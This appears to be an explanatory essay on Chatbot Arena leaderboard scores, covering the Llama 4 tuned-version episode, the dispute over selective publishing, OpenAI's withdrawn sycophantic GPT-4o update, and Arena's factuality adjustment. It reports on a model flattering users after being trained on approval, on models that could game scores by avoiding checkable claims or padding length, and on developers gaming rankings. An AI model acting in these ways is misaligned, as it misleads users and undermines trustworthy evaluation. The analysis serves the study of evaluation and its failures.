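Arena scores rate models rather than people, but developers compete for them. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but the downloadable version was a different model. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was customized "to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

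The tuned version earned its score with real votes. The mistake was using that score to represent another model. Style was probably part of its appeal, since its rank fell when Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone and formatting in their sentiment study. Meta didn't need behavior ratings to make the tuned version appealing, because a developer can tune a model directly on people's choices, and training will reinforce whatever behaviors voters reward.

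Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favored large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release, and that developers could publish their best result and keep the others private. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which they could use to tune their models.

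In a published reply, Arena said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that large companies submitted more models because they built more. It also disputed the study's suggestion that selecting the best version could raise a score by 100 points or more, saying the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

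A rough calculation supports a figure of that size when the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes in near-even battles, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores will be about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. The same effect makes an optimizer overpay for soccer players. New votes gradually remove the error, as Arena pointed out. The company promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 votes had arrived after release. If a score pools old and new votes, those 2,000 would reduce an 11-point error to about 7.

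The calculation covers only luck. If the versions differ in how much they please voters, the winner has a real advantage that new votes won't remove. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is true if voters reward what matters, but a real gain in votes can come from tone as well as substance. In the Llama 4 case, the version that did well in battles was not the one the developer released.

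The two sides also disagreed about training on arena data. Singh and colleagues reported that adding it improved a model's performance by up to 112%. Arena replied that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI instead of human voters. The result is good evidence that arena data helps on that kind of test, but it doesn't show how many more human votes a model would win.

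In response to the study, Arena also said it would mark the models it had retired from battles and state explicitly that every developer could test several versions.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

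OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numbers looked good.

This failure came from rewarding approval without separately checking how the model earned it, not from arena votes or a behavior regression. There was already reason to watch for the problem, because a regression on votes in a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues had shown that people favor responses that agree with their views.

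### Adding factual accuracy to the score

Voters also often can't tell whether a response is true. Arena tried to correct for this in July 2026 by introducing a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), accuracy has a weight of 25% when a visitor switches the adjustment on, but it is off in the standard leaderboard.

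Arena randomly selects battles and extracts the claims in each response that someone could check on the web. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these probabilities against a set of verified examples. The response with the higher average wins the "factuality battle", by more when the gap is larger. A Bradley–Terry regression then finds the model strengths that minimize

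(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factuality results

plus a small ridge penalty, with w = 0.25. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B but averages only 40% in their factuality battles. If each error is an average over its own battles, the combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and A's lead falls from about 70 points to 35. To lose the lead altogether, A would have to average less than 20% on factuality. If A won only 52% of votes, anything below 44% would be enough. The adjustment therefore matters most among models that voters like about equally, which is often the situation at the top of the leaderboard.

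Arena had checked more than two million claims at launch, and 87% of those in its Text Arena were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual on average, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more, so votes should not be treated as judgments of truth. Some *DSArena* users similarly chose better charts over more correct analysis.

The method checks for errors directly, whereas style control treats formatting as a sign that voters may have overlooked them. Long, well-formatted responses keep their votes and lose points only if their claims are less accurate. But a response with nine true claims and one false one loses to a response with a single true claim. A response with no checkable claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats an untruthful one, so a model could protect its factuality score by avoiding checkable claims.

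Arena relies on the votes to prevent this, and they should when factuality has a weight of 25%. In the Arena data that Movva and colleagues studied, a response that refused a request won about 35% of otherwise even battles. Adding a tie on factuality at that weight raises the result to only 39%. Arena describes its fact-checking as very pedantic, so it doesn't recommend a weight of 100%. If developers start to train for this score, it will need the same scrutiny as the votes.

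### Which uses are riskiest

How much a wrong rating matters depends on what it changes and whether anyone is likely to notice the mistake.

Using the ratings only to describe votes carries the least risk. An analyst can accurately report that responses with tables won more often than similar responses without them, and publish the uncertainty interval and the other terms in the regression. Readers may still mistake the rating for advice to add tables.

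Ratings are also fairly safe for choosing what to test, because the experiment can reveal a mistake. Testing a behavior that has no effect may waste only a few thousand votes. Overlooking a useful behavior because its rating is near zero is a bigger problem, since nobody may ever test it. Ridge regression shrinks the ratings of rare behaviors toward zero the most, so a developer should reserve some tests for behaviors with low ratings and wide intervals.

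Correcting a leaderboard is riskier because the ratings affect how the public sees other people's models. If the rating for length is too high by 0.1 per standard deviation, a model whose responses are consistently one standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 17 points it deserved. Where models are close, that can change several ranks, and deleting a handful of votes can already change the order. Publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings together lets readers see how much the correction changes. Arena does this for factuality by making the adjustment optional.

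Training rewards are the riskiest use of these ratings, because training pushes a model beyond the differences between existing responses that the ratings describe. Suppose x hundred extra words change the log-odds of winning by 0.3x − 0.05x². Battles between responses of similar length give a rating of about 0.3 per hundred words. A reward based on that rating keeps rising with length, so a response with 800 extra words has a predicted win rate of 92%. Its actual win rate would be 31%, because the benefit of extra words peaks at 300 and is gone by 600.

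Confounding also does more harm when ratings are used as training rewards. If compliments have a positive rating only because they accompany agreement with the user, training on the rating will fill responses with compliments that win no votes. If agreement itself wins votes, the reward can work as intended and still produce a sycophantic model. A developer should therefore reward a behavior only after an experiment has measured its effect at the levels of the behavior that training will produce, and should test the trained model for factual errors and sycophancy separately from its votes.
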